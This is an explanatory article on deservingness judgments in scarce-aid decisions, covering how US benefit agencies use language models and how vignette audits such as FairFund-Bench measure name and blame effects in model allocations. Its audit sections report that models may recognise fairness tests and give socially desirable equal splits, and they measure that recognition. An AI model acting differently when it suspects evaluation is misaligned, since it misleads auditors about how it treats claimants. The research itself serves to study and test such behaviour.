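# Deservingness judgments by language models asked to allocate scarce aid

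## What deservingness means and where language models are used in aid decisions

Deservingness is the judgment that a person should or should not receive help because of facts about them other than those that decide formal eligibility. Suppose two men, Paul and Mark, ask a local charity for help with rent. Each is a month behind, has the same small savings, and has been threatened with eviction by his landlord. Paul lost his job when his employer cut its workforce. Mark lost his after a supervisor caught him drinking on shift. The charity helps tenants of the town who have a low income and a letter from their landlord. Both men qualify, but the charity has money left for only one of them. Many people would pay Paul's rent and say he deserves it more.

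Large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply, are now used to process the files of people in much the same position. American states are introducing them in unemployment benefits, food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A model that reads Mark's letter also reads about the drinking. Whether it gives weight to that detail, and whether it should, depends partly on the kind of judgment the charity wants.

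### Eligibility, entitlement, need and expected benefit

Paul and Mark are both eligible, meaning they meet the charity's conditions, but neither has an entitlement, which is a claim the payer must honour. Someone who qualifies for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food aid program, has an entitlement, while someone who qualifies for a charity's rent fund may get nothing once the money runs out. Open judgments of deservingness tend to happen when people are eligible but not entitled, because everyone left in the queue meets the rules and somebody still has to choose among them.

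Need is how badly off a person would be without help, and it is equal here because both men face the same eviction. Expected benefit is how much good the money would do, and it is easy to confuse with desert. A charity worker who doesn't blame Mark might still pass him over, expecting that because he is still drinking he will miss next month's rent too and lose the flat anyway. News that Mark had entered treatment would change that forecast, but not the opinion that he brought the trouble on himself.

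A cue is a detail in a case description that may change the judgment. A single cue can affect a decision through either blame or a prediction, and the decision alone does not show which.

### The CARIN criteria

Most research on how the public judges claimants starts from five criteria that the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot set out in 2000. He and Femke Roosma restated them in the introduction to a 2017 collection, and van Oorschot, Roosma and colleagues (2017), in *The social legitimacy of targeted welfare*, applied them to the users of many kinds of benefit and service. The initials spell CARIN:

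- Control: how far people hold the claimant responsible for being in need. Paul does well on this criterion and Mark does badly.
- Attitude: whether the claimant seems grateful, compliant or willing to make an effort. A letter that thanks the charity for its time makes a different impression from one that demands the money.
- Reciprocity: what the claimant has given or will give in return, such as work, taxes or care for others. Twenty years of tax payments would count here, and so would looking after a disabled neighbour.
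- Identity: how close the claimant is to the group that pays or decides, for example by nationality, race or class. A surname may be the only sign of it in a file.
- Need: how badly off the claimant is without help. A tenant with three children stands to lose more from an eviction than a single man whose sister has a spare room.

Need is on this list although it differs from deservingness, since a person can be desperate and still strike others as undeserving. Van Oorschot included it because people are more willing to help someone who is desperate.

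In *Who should get what and why?*, Laenen and Roosma describe people as scoring whole groups, such as the elderly or the unemployed, on these criteria. A caseworker instead has a file on one person, and may fill gaps in it with assumptions based on the reputation of that person's group.

The criteria overlap. Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2021), in *A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions*, reviewed how researchers had measured them and found the same behaviour used to measure different criteria. Under the usual definitions, actively looking for work is both evidence of a good attitude and a form of reciprocity. One study used age to measure both control and reciprocity. Another, on health care, used patients' conduct before and during illness to measure both control and attitude.

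Their remedy is to limit attitude to symbolic gestures such as a smile, limit reciprocity to past contributions, and add "effort" as a criterion for what the claimant is doing now. If a model favors claimants who look for work, a tester therefore cannot tell from that preference alone which criterion is behind it.

### The deservingness heuristic

The Danish political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his co-authors have a simpler account. They argue that people quickly classify a claimant as either unlucky or lazy, rather than working through a list of criteria, and that this largely settles whether they want to help. This kind of mental shortcut, called a heuristic, lets a voter who knows little about social policy form a coherent opinion from one or two cues.

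*The Deserving and the Undeserving* (Fink et al., 2023) illustrates the two types with a middle-aged woman who loses her job when her employer goes bankrupt and a young man who quits because he dislikes the work. This pair would make a poor test because the two people differ in age and sex as well as in how their jobs ended.

On this account, the shortcut relies on a mental system for detecting cheats. As Knotz and colleagues summarise the idea, this system probably originated in early hunter-gatherer societies, where it would have helped people notice those who took from others without giving back.

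The two accounts lead to different predictions. If each of the five criteria matters independently, Mark's gratitude or nationality should matter even to a reader who knows exactly why he lost his job. If people are mainly sorting the unlucky from the lazy, those details should matter chiefly when the cause is unclear, as indirect evidence of which type he is. Great need might also outweigh some blame under the five criteria, but this is less likely if people quickly sort others into two types.

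Language models could sort claimants in the same way because they learn from text written by people who do. Experiments suggest that models often give less to people blamed for their own need. Petersen's evolutionary explanation cannot apply to models, because they did not evolve through natural selection.

### Rules that already contain these criteria

Some programmes make deservingness part of eligibility. A programme rule is a criterion that the law or the aid organisation sets for deciding cases. Several well-known rules closely match a CARIN criterion.

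Unemployment insurance rules include control as a criterion. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Colorado an adjudicator checks whether the claimant earned enough in the relevant period and lost the job through no fault of their own. A claimant who was laid off meets the second condition, and one who left to care for a sick relative can meet it too. The employer is notified of the claim and may dispute it by alleging that the claimant was dismissed for cause or resigned without good reason. Paul would probably receive this benefit after few questions. Mark's former employer could contest his claim, and an adjudicator who then refused him for misconduct would be applying control as the law defines it.

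English housing law does something similar. Under the Housing Act 1996, a person is intentionally homeless if they lost their home because of something they deliberately did or failed to do, and it would have been reasonable for them to go on living there. Councils owe such people much less than they owe other homeless households with a priority need, typically advice and accommodation for a limited time. If Mark had spent his rent money on drink and lost the flat, a council might well find him intentionally homeless.

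Work requirements involve reciprocity, and also effort, which van Oorschot's definition places under attitude. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the American tax and spending law of July 2025, extended them in SNAP and introduced them for adults who gained Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act. These adults must complete qualifying activities or show that they are exempt. According to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026), 44 state programmes must re-examine millions of people by January 2027.

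Tests of residence and nationality make aid depend partly on identity. Britain applies a habitual residence test to its main means-tested benefits. In the United States, Michigan and 21 other states sued over federal SNAP guidance that would exclude refugees, people with asylum and other groups of noncitizens (Dhandapani, 2025). The states argued that the guidance could also wrongly exclude lawful permanent residents.

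Such rules can cut off aid to many people. SNAP lost more than 4 million participants, about 10 percent, between July 2025 and March 2026, according to a count by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, cited by the news outlet The Nevada Independent. Nevada lost about 15 percent, largely because of the new work requirements and narrower eligibility for noncitizens. *167K Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer* (Rahman, 2026) points to paperwork as well as the work requirements in Michigan. A rule that requires effort can therefore also remove people who made the effort but failed to document it.

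Public opinion helps explain which groups legislators apply these conditions to. Knotz and colleagues note that governments usually impose tougher job-search duties on young unemployed people first and often exempt older workers, whom the public sees more favourably.

The rent charity, by contrast, has no rule about drinking. If a caseworker or a model scores Mark lower because of his drinking, it affects the outcome even though nobody with authority over the fund decided it should. A foreign surname, a curt tone or a mention of an old conviction could affect the decision in the same way. This matters when judging models because a model that refuses unemployment benefit after proven misconduct may be applying the law correctly, but a model that reduces a rent grant for the same conduct has added its own criterion.

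Rules and cues are harder to separate when a rule uses a word that needs interpretation. The new Medicaid law exempts people who are medically frail, which depends on whether a serious or complex condition significantly impairs work. Stanford Health Policy describes proposals by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, who single out this determination as risky to hand to AI because it is subjective. Front-line officials, whom researchers call street-level bureaucrats, have made such decisions for decades, applying programme rules with some discretion. An official who finds a claimant sympathetic can interpret "significantly impairs" generously and stay within the rule, and a model could do the same.

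### What models do in benefit agencies

Much of the recent interest is financial. Under the 2025 law, most states whose SNAP payment error rate reaches 6 percent will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefit costs, which the federal government used to cover in full. The national rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026). States are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that check applications for mistakes before benefits go out, according to *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (Marketplace, 2026).

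The error rate covers overpayments and underpayments to people on the programme, but leaves out eligible people whom a state turned away. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 percent of SNAP denials are incorrect.

Michigan has the most advanced publicly known use of AI in aid decisions. Its health department told state senators in March 2026 that an AI case reader would let it scan every SNAP case before payment and flag those most likely to contain errors, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The tool, MiCARA, combines AI with rule-based indicators. Blake reported 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per review. Officials have not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case.

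It is also unclear whether a language model reads these files. The department said its platform is Google's Vertex AI, which supports both generative models and other machine learning. It also said that it does not use "public-facing generative AI" to process cases.

In May 2026 the civic-technology nonprofit Code for America announced a SNAP Policy Navigator for caseworkers, built on Anthropic's language model Claude. According to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026), a caseworker can ask how a change in a client's income affects benefits and get a plain-language answer with citations and suggested next steps. The tool does not determine eligibility. Because caseworkers can ask general questions, it may also need few details about the client, so fewer cues about deservingness could influence its answers.

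Nevada's project brings the model much closer to the decision. The state's employment department, DETR, has built a Google-based tool for appeals over unemployment benefits. As the agency described the process before launch, a human referee holds the hearing, then the tool reviews the record and the relevant law and drafts a ruling that the referee must sign. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the model retrieves passages from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and the material it processes can include details of a claimant's health, family and finances. Drawing on earlier appeals should make rulings more consistent, but if past referees were harsher on some kinds of claimant, the tool could also apply that harshness more consistently.

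Accounts of how well the tool works conflict. DETR's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), claimed turnaround times up to 75 percent shorter and "significantly improved" consistency and equity, but gave no measure of equity. In March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed documents, though the director said staff had since fixed these faults. The contract required 90 percent of rulings to be correct, as judged by staff. A later opinion column in The Nevada Independent, *Wrong answers, faster*, described the tool as in use. The newspaper's account of testing and delay is a safer guide to the tool's performance before launch than the award entry, which was written to win a prize.

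Better evidence comes from a more modest use in Colorado, where Magesh and colleagues worked with the state's labour department to train open language models on past unemployment claims. One model suggests topics for follow-up, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift, and another drafts questions about the topics the adjudicator selects. In a randomised trial on past cases, the researchers compared questions written by the model alone, by adjudicators using the model and by unaided adjudicators.

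The adjudicators liked the system, and its output was clearly better than the historical record. But it did not improve quality or speed compared with colleagues who worked unaided in the same trial, though it may have reduced differences between adjudicators. The trial took place in a closed test environment, so it is not evidence of live use. The results give reason to doubt agencies that report success by comparing a new tool with their own past performance.

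Applicants also interact with models directly. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, and that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim. Such chatbots don't decide who receives aid, but a discouraging answer could keep someone from applying.

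*AI-Powered SNAP Modernization* describes focus groups that the American Public Human Services Association ran with 13 current or recent SNAP recipients. Some participants thought a chatbot might treat them with more dignity than an official would, a hope that rests on the belief that a machine will not look down on them. The sample is too small to represent all 36 million SNAP recipients.

### Older scores and automated rules

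Many of the systems in the news are not language models. Nevada also pays for a product from the software company SAS that scores potential errors in its SNAP caseload by risk, so that workers can start with the cases most likely to contain them. West Virginia has bought the same product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027, Blake reported. In 2020 GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, worked with the government of Togo to select recipients using a machine-learning model that estimated poverty from mobile-phone records.

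Other systems execute rules in code. Michigan's MiDAS, which dates from 2013, treated any discrepancy in an unemployment claim, however minor, as fraud, and averaged income in a way that created discrepancies. It accused more than 40,000 people in two years. The state's auditor later examined 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93 percent involved no fraud, according to Michigan Advance. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who was eligible for Medicaid but went without coverage in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system. She fought for months before the state corrected it.

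These failures were serious, but they were not judgments of deservingness in any ordinary sense. MiDAS had no access to a claimant's tone. A conventional score uses the fields its designers supply, such as income, household size or payment history. Those fields can stand in for race or class, but an auditor can at least list them. A language model processes the whole letter, including the applicant's name, spelling, apology and mention of drinking, and these details can affect the output even if nobody chose them as inputs.

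The label "AI" in a press release does not show which kind of system is in use. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that the Kansas labour department's new platform includes "auto-adjudication", which leaves staff to handle the cases that need human judgment. The term could refer to a language model or to fixed rules for uncontested claims.

### How a cue can act before the decision

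Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that people make the final decisions on SNAP, and in 2025 APHSA told its focus groups that SNAP policy did not allow AI to make those decisions. If these statements are accurate, no model refuses food aid to anyone, but a model's reaction to a cue could still have an effect.

A summary has to leave things out. If Mark appealed against a refusal of unemployment benefit, a summary of his hearing might open with his drinking and omit his eleven years of good service, or do the reverse, and either version could be accurate in every sentence. Suggested questions are also selective. An adjudicator who receives three questions about alcohol and none about the employer's disciplinary procedure will probably end up with a file that is mostly about alcohol.

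A flagged claim gets more scrutiny, which can mean delays and more documents for the claimant to find. Some groups can be flagged more often than others even if nobody judges them undeserving. Michigan's chief operating officer for health told senators that the largest errors in dollar terms come from larger households. A tool that targeted those errors would send more questions to larger households, which have more people to feed.

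Rankings affect who gets aid whenever time or money runs out before every applicant has been considered. If the rent charity asked a model to rank its applicants and a trustee then approved them from the top, the trustee would make every decision but might never consider Mark if the model ranked him low.

How many of a model's errors a human reviewer corrects depends on what the reviewer sees and how much time they have. Nevada officials said their tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and checking it would take another 10 to 30, compared with 10 minutes to several hours for a referee working without it. In a complicated case, the tool can save time only if the referee reads less of the record or relies on the draft to organise it. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, who examined the project's contract and security documents, warned The Nevada Independent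 that reviewers could trust the output too much.

In *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan asks for the criteria the SNAP tool uses to flag cases, its error rates for applicants with limited English or incomplete paperwork, and any record of whether staff see its reasoning or only its output. An eligibility worker who sees only a flag cannot tell whether it came from a mismatched pay stub or from something in the applicant's story that no rule mentions.

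## How vignette audits measure the effect of a cue

A tester can write Mark's letter twice, once with the drinking and once without it, and compare the model's scores, which an eligibility worker who sees only a flag cannot do. Social scientists have used short written cases, called vignettes, to study human judgments since the 1970s, and audits of language models use the same method and most of the same statistics.

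### Varying several cues at once

A single pair of letters is weak evidence. If the letters differ in several ways, nobody can tell which difference mattered. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) describes an experiment on attitudes to immigration in which researchers changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so they could not separate their effects. If the letters differ in only one detail, the result may hold only for that letter. For example, drinking might count much more heavily against a single man than against a father of three.

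A factorial vignette deals with both problems by varying many details independently. The researcher picks the dimensions, such as the cause of the need, the claimant's name and the claimant's age, and two or more levels for each. A computer then picks a random level of each dimension for every letter, or the researcher uses all the combinations. Either way, each name appears about equally often with each cause and each age. A difference between the average scores for two names must then come from the names or from chance.

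This difference estimates what Hainmueller and colleagues call the average marginal component effect, the change in the outcome when one detail switches from one level to another, averaged over all the other details. Their proof does not depend on a theory of how the judge reaches a decision, which is useful when the judge is a language model.

Baumberg Geiger (2020), in *Disabled but Not Deserving?*, used the method on nearly 4,000 people in Britain and Norway. Each read three descriptions of people out of work, most of them disabled, and scored from 0 to 10 how much each person deserved government support. For claimants who were not disabled, dismissal for misconduct lowered the score by 2.0 points compared with a blameless job loss. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data, was 1.7 to 2.2. The claimant's gender changed the score by only 0.1,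 and that interval included zero.

The number of possible vignettes grows quickly as dimensions are added. Seven dimensions with four levels each give 16,384 combinations, as Edgar Treischl and Tobias Wolbring note in *Vignette Analysis*, edited by Verneuer-Emre, Eifler and Dülmer (2022). In the studies they reviewed, each person rated nine vignettes on average. People get tired, and they remember the last case while reading the next. A model can score thousands of cases, each in a fresh session, but the analysis has to account for the fact that all the answers come from a single respondent.

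Analysts usually estimate the effects with a regression, which in outline is:

outcome = baseline + effect of the cue + effect of the scenario + random intercepts + error

The scenario is the underlying story, such as a broken car or a hospital bill. A random intercept adjusts for a source whose ratings are consistently high or low, such as a model that gives almost everyone 4 out of 5. The error is the remaining variation. Without the random intercepts, the regression would treat all the answers as independent, and the confidence intervals could be too narrow.

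Rating points, rank positions and dollars are not comparable, so analysts often divide an effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies. The result is Cohen's *d*:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 counts as small. Because *d* is the gap between mean ratings divided by their standard deviation, the same gap produces a larger *d* for models than for people if the models' ratings vary less. Peng, Aassve and Cavalli (2026), in *AI as Respondent*, gave five models vignettes about ideal families that people in China and the United States had already rated. The variance of the models' ratings was between 1.1 and 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for people. A gap of half a point would therefore be a *d* of about 0.3 for people and nearly 0.5 for the least variable model.

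### A worked example

Suppose the rent charity tests a model on 400 invented letters. Half blame the missed rent on a layoff and half on a dismissal for drinking. Half carry a name that Americans mostly associate with White men and half a name they mostly associate with Black men. Each of the four combinations has 100 letters, and for each letter the model proposes a grant of up to $1,000. These are the average grants, also invented:

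| Cause of need | White-associated name | Black-associated name | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff | $600 | $610 | $605 |
| Dismissal for drinking | $480 | $430 | $455 |
| Average | $540 | $520 | |

The effect of the cause is the difference between the row averages, so a layoff raises the aid by $150. The effect of the name is the difference between the column averages, so a Black-associated name lowers the aid by $20.

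The name does not have the same effect in both rows, though. It adds $10 after a layoff and takes away $50 after a dismissal for drinking. The difference between those two effects, −$50 − $10 = −$60, is the interaction. In this example the model penalises drinking more heavily when the claimant has a Black-associated name. Written as a regression, with "Black" and "drinking" equal to 1 when they apply and 0 when they do not, the table becomes:

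grant = 600 + 10 × Black − 120 × drinking − 60 × (Black × drinking)

The 10 in this equation is the effect of the name after a layoff. A reader who mistook it for the overall effect would conclude that the model favours Black claimants, but on average the model gives them less.

Suppose that grants within each cell have a standard deviation of $200. The *d* is then 0.75 for the cause and −0.10 for the name. With 200 letters on each side of the comparison, the confidence interval extends about $39 either way. The effect of the cause is clear, but the effect of the name could be anything from −$59 to +$19. The interval for the interaction is twice as wide, from −$138 to +$18. An audit large enough to detect an average effect can therefore miss an interaction of the same size.

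The average also depends on the mix of letters. Half of the invented claimants had lost their jobs through drinking. If only one in ten real applicants had, the average effect of the name would be 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $50, or +$4, and the same model would appear to favour Black claimants slightly. Hainmueller and colleagues ask researchers to report and justify the mix they used.

### How FairFund-Bench works

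Audits of race and gender bias in language models have often contradicted one another, sometimes about the same model. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that two models preferred women's names when choosing among job candidates but proposed lower salaries for women when considering candidates one at a time. In July 2026 Martin Lukk of the University of Toronto proposed that the format of the audit could explain much of the disagreement, and tested this in *FairFund-Bench* by presenting the same requests for financial help in different formats.

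The requests start from 15 scenarios, five each about medical bills, rent and education. Every scenario has a fixed opening and closing, with a middle paragraph in five versions. These versions are the causal framings, meaning accounts of why the need arose. In one rent scenario the claimant has lost shifts for lack of a working car. The five versions then run as follows:

- No cause: the claimant does not say what happened to the car.
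- Structural: an accident damaged it.
- Self-cause: the claimant put off having the engine checked until it failed.
- Stigma without redemption: the claimant crashed and got a drunk-driving charge.
- Stigma with redemption: the same crash, but the claimant takes responsibility and has started counselling.

Lukk wrote 75 templates by hand, five versions of each of 15 scenarios, to keep a language model's biases out of the test material. Lukk used 1.29 million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to typical lengths and common stories.

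Names indicate race and gender. Crossing the 75 templates with four racial groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and two genders gives 600 requests. Each of the eight groups has five full names, such as Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. From a set rated by survey respondents, Lukk chose names seen as about equally competent and hard-working, because differences in perceived diligence could otherwise look like an effect of race.

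The models then performed three tasks. In the rate task, a model gave a single request a priority from 1 to 5. In the rank task, it put several requests in order. In the allocate task, it divided $10,000 among them. It had to answer in whole numbers, with no explanation.

Lukk presented requests in groups, called bundles, of two kinds. A transparent bundle for race contains the same letter four times with only the name changed, which makes the purpose fairly obvious. A disguised bundle contains four different stories from the same category, so Emily Johnson might have the broken car in one bundle and Aisha Washington in another. Across the whole set, each racial group appears equally often with each story and in each position in the list, which makes the groups' averages comparable even though the requests within a single disguised bundle are not. Gender bundles contain two requests, and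 causal framing bundles contain five.

Lukk tested fourteen models from seven companies this way, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three models with downloadable weights. The models produced 89,040 judgments. Lukk switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where the provider allowed it, partly to save money.

### What changing the name did

When models rated requests one at a time, they slightly favoured minority claimants. Compared with White claimants who sent the same letters, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. An advantage of 0.09 is the same on average as giving one extra point to about one in eleven claimants. Gender made no detectable difference.

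In the rankings, by contrast, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions behind White claimants, or about one place lower in every 15 bundles. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, but the confidence interval just included zero, so the reversal is clearest for Asian claimants. Black claimants lost their advantage but had no detectable penalty.

Presentation mattered most in the allocate task. When transparent bundles varied race or gender, the median model gave every claimant the same amount every time. The main exception was xAI's Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the race bundles. In disguised bundles, the median rate of equal splitting fell to 2 percent for race and 28 percent for gender. The mean gap between White claimants and the other groups was $36 in transparent bundles and $121 in disguised ones. The mean gender gap was $25 in transparent bundles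 and $102 in disguised ones.

The average gap of $121 is about 5 percent of an equal share, which is $2,500 when four people split $10,000. That could matter to someone who is short on rent. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so the average does not show which group received less. It would also be above zero if names had no effect, because chance produces some gap for every model. Models split the money equally in most of the transparent bundles, which removes this chance variation, but the disguised bundles still contain it. Some of the increase from $36 to $121 could therefore be due to chance.

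When standardised across tasks, the differences between demographic groups averaged between 0.03 and 0.08 in Cohen's *d* for individual models, well below the usual threshold for a small effect. Varying the explanation of why the need arose changed the amount of money allocated several times as much as varying the names did.

Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may detect that they are being tested and give the socially desirable answer. They may have learned from training material to treat this kind of prompt in a particular way, without inferring its purpose. Or they may be giving the right answer, since two people with the same needs should get the same amount whatever their names. Lukk adds that the third explanation fits poorly with the disparities in disguised bundles, where names are just as irrelevant.

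### The replication in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking occurs outside charitable aid. They took 12 name-free profiles each for hiring, consumer lending and emergency triage, and added the 40 names that Lukk had used. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, most of them newer than Lukk's. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3.

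The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in bundles of four. The researchers also added two kinds of control bundle. In one, the four profiles were identical except for an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. In the other, the profiles differed in quality but all the names came from the same demographic group, so any apparent group difference had to be a false positive.

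The researchers planned 36 comparisons, one for each combination of four groups, three fields and three formats. Even if names had no effect, 36 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce about two apparent findings. The researchers therefore applied a standard correction for multiple tests, after which none of the differences remained statistically significant.

Their main test, chosen before they collected data, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. That interval is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's, so the test was inconclusive.

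The ratings look a little like Lukk's. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, about half of Lukk's 0.09, while the difference in triage was close to zero. The intervals for hiring and lending both excluded zero before correction, so a small advantage for Black applicants in ratings could well be real, even though it failed the stricter test. In an exploratory check, the advantage in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 when two of the models could reason before answering. This matters because an agency might well use a model with reasoning switched on.

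#### How much a null result can rule out

An audit can fail to find a difference that exists. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the sensitivity of their method by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checking whether the analysis recovered them. It detected the planted gaps of 0.50 and 0.25, estimating them at 0.48 and 0.19. For gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were close to the planted values, but their intervals included zero. The method could therefore reliably find effects several times larger than those in dispute, but not effects as small as Lukk's.

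They also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect as large as a chosen margin, whereas an ordinary test checks whether they rule out zero. For ranking, the margin was Lukk's 0.067 positions. After adding 600 hiring bundles to the original 150, the researchers could exclude any effect larger than 0.052 positions. For ratings in hiring, they could exclude an advantage above 0.084 points, just under Lukk's 0.090. The ranking data for lending and triage were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of the published size.

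This is the strongest evidence in the replication, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers disclose that they decided to collect the extra hiring data after seeing their first estimate. Second, the narrow bound on ranking comes from comparing Black with White applicants, while its margin comes from Lukk's result for Asian claimants. Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. The bound therefore makes a penalty against Black job applicants unlikely but doesn't rule out one against Asian applicants.

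Finally, the researchers ran Lukk's aid requests through their five models. Black claimants again scored 0.193 points higher in ratings, and Asian claimants again placed 0.064 positions worse in rankings. Both intervals included zero, so the results match Lukk's in direction but don't confirm the effects.

The replication is evidence that the reversal is not a general feature of language models, so a result from charity requests may not carry over to hiring. It does not refute Lukk's finding about aid. Lukk also required a strict ranking, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, so part of the original reversal may come from forcing models to rank one claimant above another without a reason. A charity that needs an ordered list would also force models to make such choices.

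The researchers caught a mistake in their own work that shows why crossing the cues matters. In the part of the study that tested reworded rating instructions, the schedule had paired Black-associated names with weaker applications. These averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the applications with White-associated names. As a result, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points when the wording changed, but the effect shrank to −0.01 once the researchers compared the groups on the same applications.

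### Ties, list position and recognising a test

Vohra and Ravikiran found that models split aid equally in every bundle where only the racial association of the name varied, and in every bundle where only a hobby or neighbourhood varied. Lukk had suggested that equal splitting was specific to race and gender, because models rarely did so when the causes of need differed. The hobby and neighbourhood results suggest that models split aid equally whenever nothing relevant differs, and that they treat the cause of need as relevant.

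It does not rule out test recognition, though. In a fresh session, the researchers showed each model one of its own requests and asked what the request was for. In open-ended answers, the models described 89 percent each of the transparent race bundles and the hobby bundles as tests of fairness or bias. Identical letters and an obvious test always occurred together, so the data cannot show which caused the ties.

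How often models recognise a disguised test depends on how they are asked. When the possible answers included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", models chose it for 70 percent of disguised bundles and for 74 percent of the control bundles that contained no demographic comparison. When that answer was not suggested, they described only 2 percent of disguised bundles as fairness tests. The disguise seems to work reasonably well, and the multiple-choice question mainly measures the effect of suggesting the answer.

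An application's place in the list mattered about as much as any name. In disguised bundles, the application listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. That difference could be due to chance, so position may not matter more than names do. Both audits rotated the order, so the position effect did not bias their estimates for names. A charity that gives letters to a model alphabetically or in order of arrival would not have this protection, and might give the same people a small advantage every time.

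### What these audits leave out

Lukk did not ask people to judge the same 600 requests, so the comparison with human judgment rests on surveys that used other cases and questions. Peng and colleagues compared models with people directly. The models broadly matched people on which features made a family seem ideal, but they disagreed with one another less than people do and missed differences between men's and women's responses. A model might similarly match average public opinion about aid while missing most of the disagreement among people.

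A name is an imprecise cue because it may suggest class, age or foreignness as well as race. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how strongly each model associated the names with particular groups, so a weak response could mean that the model treats groups equally or that it barely associated the name with a group. Lukk notes that other signals of identity, such as dialect or an explicit statement, can give different and even contradictory results for the same model.

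Treischl and Wolbring warn that human readers fill gaps in a vignette with their own expectations and stereotypes. Language models could do the same. If a letter leaves out the claimant's savings, a reader may assume different savings for Emily Johnson and Aisha Washington. The name would then affect the decision through a guess about need, and stating the same bank balance for both women might remove the effect.

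Audit results also depend heavily on wording chosen by a few people. One author wrote all of Lukk's scenarios. Averaging over 15 of them reduces the influence of any single phrase but does not remove a habit of wording that appears in all of them. Some changes to the instructions also affect results. Vohra and Ravikiran found that neutral paraphrases made no detectable difference to the race comparison, but in a subset of Lukk's requests, asking models to consider who was "most deserving" more than doubled one of the gaps between causes of need.

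*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that adding one short sentence meant to push the model towards an option shifted its choices in triage dilemmas by an average of 15 percentage points. A line in an agency's instructions about protecting public funds, or about treating applicants with compassion, could plausibly affect a model's decisions more than any name in these audits.

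A concern with human respondents is that their answers to a vignette may not predict what they do, and Treischl and Wolbring found the evidence mixed. A model's answer in an audit is at least the same kind of output that an agency would receive, but the model might answer differently in the agency's working conditions. Lukk's prompts contained no programme rules, no role such as "grant reviewer", no pay stubs and no earlier correspondence, and the models had to reply with only numbers. Vohra and Ravikiran got much the same results when models submitted their decisions through software functions, as they might in a working system, but these were still single decisions about short, invented files.

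Real systems may also make many small choices before anyone sees a score. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that minor assumptions could add up when software acts on someone's behalf over many steps. Their tests gave identities to the agents rather than to claimants, and they deliberately searched for biased cases, so their results don't show how common the problem is in aid decisions. A scoring audit would also miss a cue that changed only the follow-up questions a model like Colorado's suggests.

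## Control: do models give less to people blamed for their own need?

In Lukk's audit, changing the stated reason for a claimant's need affected how much money models gave far more than changing the claimant's name did. Models gave less to people who had brought the need on themselves. In a study of kidney allocation, by contrast, most models rated a patient responsible for the habit that may have damaged his kidneys, but then chose at random between him and a patient with no such history. Two models appear in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference in results.

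### Responsible for what?

Baumberg Geiger's definition of control includes blaming a claimant for failing to get out of need as well as for getting into it. Control involves three separate judgments, and a person can accept one without accepting the next.

Mark, for example, lost his job for drinking on shift and now owes a month's rent. The first judgment is about his behaviour, and most people would hold him responsible for the drinking. The second is about the need that followed. His responsibility for this is less clear, because his employer could have let a first offence pass, or might have been looking for a reason to cut a post. The third is whether Mark is responsible for going without help if the charity pays Paul's rent instead and Mark is evicted.

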